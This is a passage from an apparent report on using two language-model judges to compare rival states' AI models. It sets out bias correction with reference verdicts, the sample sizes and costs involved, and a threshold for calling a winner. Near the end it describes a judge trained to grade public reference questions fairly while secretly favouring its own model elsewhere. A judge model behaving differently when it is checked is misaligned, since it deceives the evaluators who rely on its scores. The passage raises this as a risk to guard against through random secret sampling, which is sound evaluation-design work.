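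A modest number of questions with reference verdicts can show how much each judge contributes to the disagreement. The verdicts could come from a program or from human graders whom both sides accept. For each question, the judge's lean towards side A is

(judge's score for A − reference score for A) − (judge's score for B − reference score for B).

General leniency cancels out. In the example, the average lean would be about +4 for judge A and −6 for judge B. The mean of these, −1, is the error in the two judges' average. Subtracting it from the reported gap of +1 gives the true gap of +2. If the judges share a preference for headings and lists, it appears in both leans, so subtracting their mean also removes it.

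The number of questions needed depends on how much the lean varies from one question to the next. Let σ be its standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a favour of 3 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / 3)² questions.

The judges' scores in Yang and colleagues' study give a rough estimate of σ. Scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 in absolute value on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.58. The root-mean-square difference is therefore √(0.54² + 0.58²), or 0.79, which is 7.9 points out of 100. The lean involves two answers, so if their errors are independent, σ is 7.9 × √2, or about 11.2, and the required sample is about 110 questions.

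Human graders may differ more from the judge than those two models differed from each other. Pass-or-fail grading also needs more questions, because each wrong verdict is an error of 100 points.

| Type of grading | σ, in points | Questions needed to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, judge close to the reference | 11 | 110 |
| Scores, judge less close to the reference | 20 | 350 |
| Pass or fail, judge wrong on 5% of answers | 32 | 870 |
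| Pass or fail, judge wrong on 10% of answers | 45 | 1,740 |

Detecting a favour half as large takes four times as many questions. Both judges can use the same sample, because the reference verdicts describe only the answers.

Yang and colleagues estimate the cost of human grading by assuming that three people grade each answer, each taking two to three minutes and earning $25 an hour. At that rate, grading two answers per question would cost $550 to $825 for 110 questions and $1,750 to $2,625 for 350 questions. Specialists who grade long technical answers would cost far more.

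Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the required number of human reference verdicts by more than half. This limit is likely to apply to two states comparing their best models, since there may be no stronger judge.

### When a gap is larger than the remaining bias

After the correction, uncertainty remains from the choice of test questions and from the estimate of the judges' lean. The lean might also differ between the reference questions and the real test, for example if the reference questions are about mathematics and the test includes politics. An evaluator can call one model better if

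size of the corrected gap > 1.96 × √(s² + u²) + t,

where s is the standard error of the judges' average gap on the test, u is the standard error of their average lean on the reference questions, and t is an allowance for a change in the lean between the two sets.

Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, so s is 25/√1,000, or 0.79. With 110 reference questions and σ at 11.2, u is 1.07. This value of u cautiously assumes that the two judges' errors are fully shared. Even if t is zero, the gap must exceed 2.6 points, so the corrected lead of 2 points doesn't count as a win. With 400 reference questions, the threshold falls to 1.9 and the same lead just passes, but an allowance of only 1 point for t would make it fail again.

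The states could justify setting t to zero by drawing the reference questions at random from the real test, after both sides have fixed their judges. If the reference questions were public in advance, a state could train its judge to grade those fairly and favour its own model on the rest. To grade the secret answers from a random draw, the states would then need either an approved program inside the sealed system or human graders whom both states trust to read them. If they can't agree on either, they should call a winner only when both judges put the same model ahead and the smaller lead exceeds its sampling error plus the largest shared bias they consider plausible.
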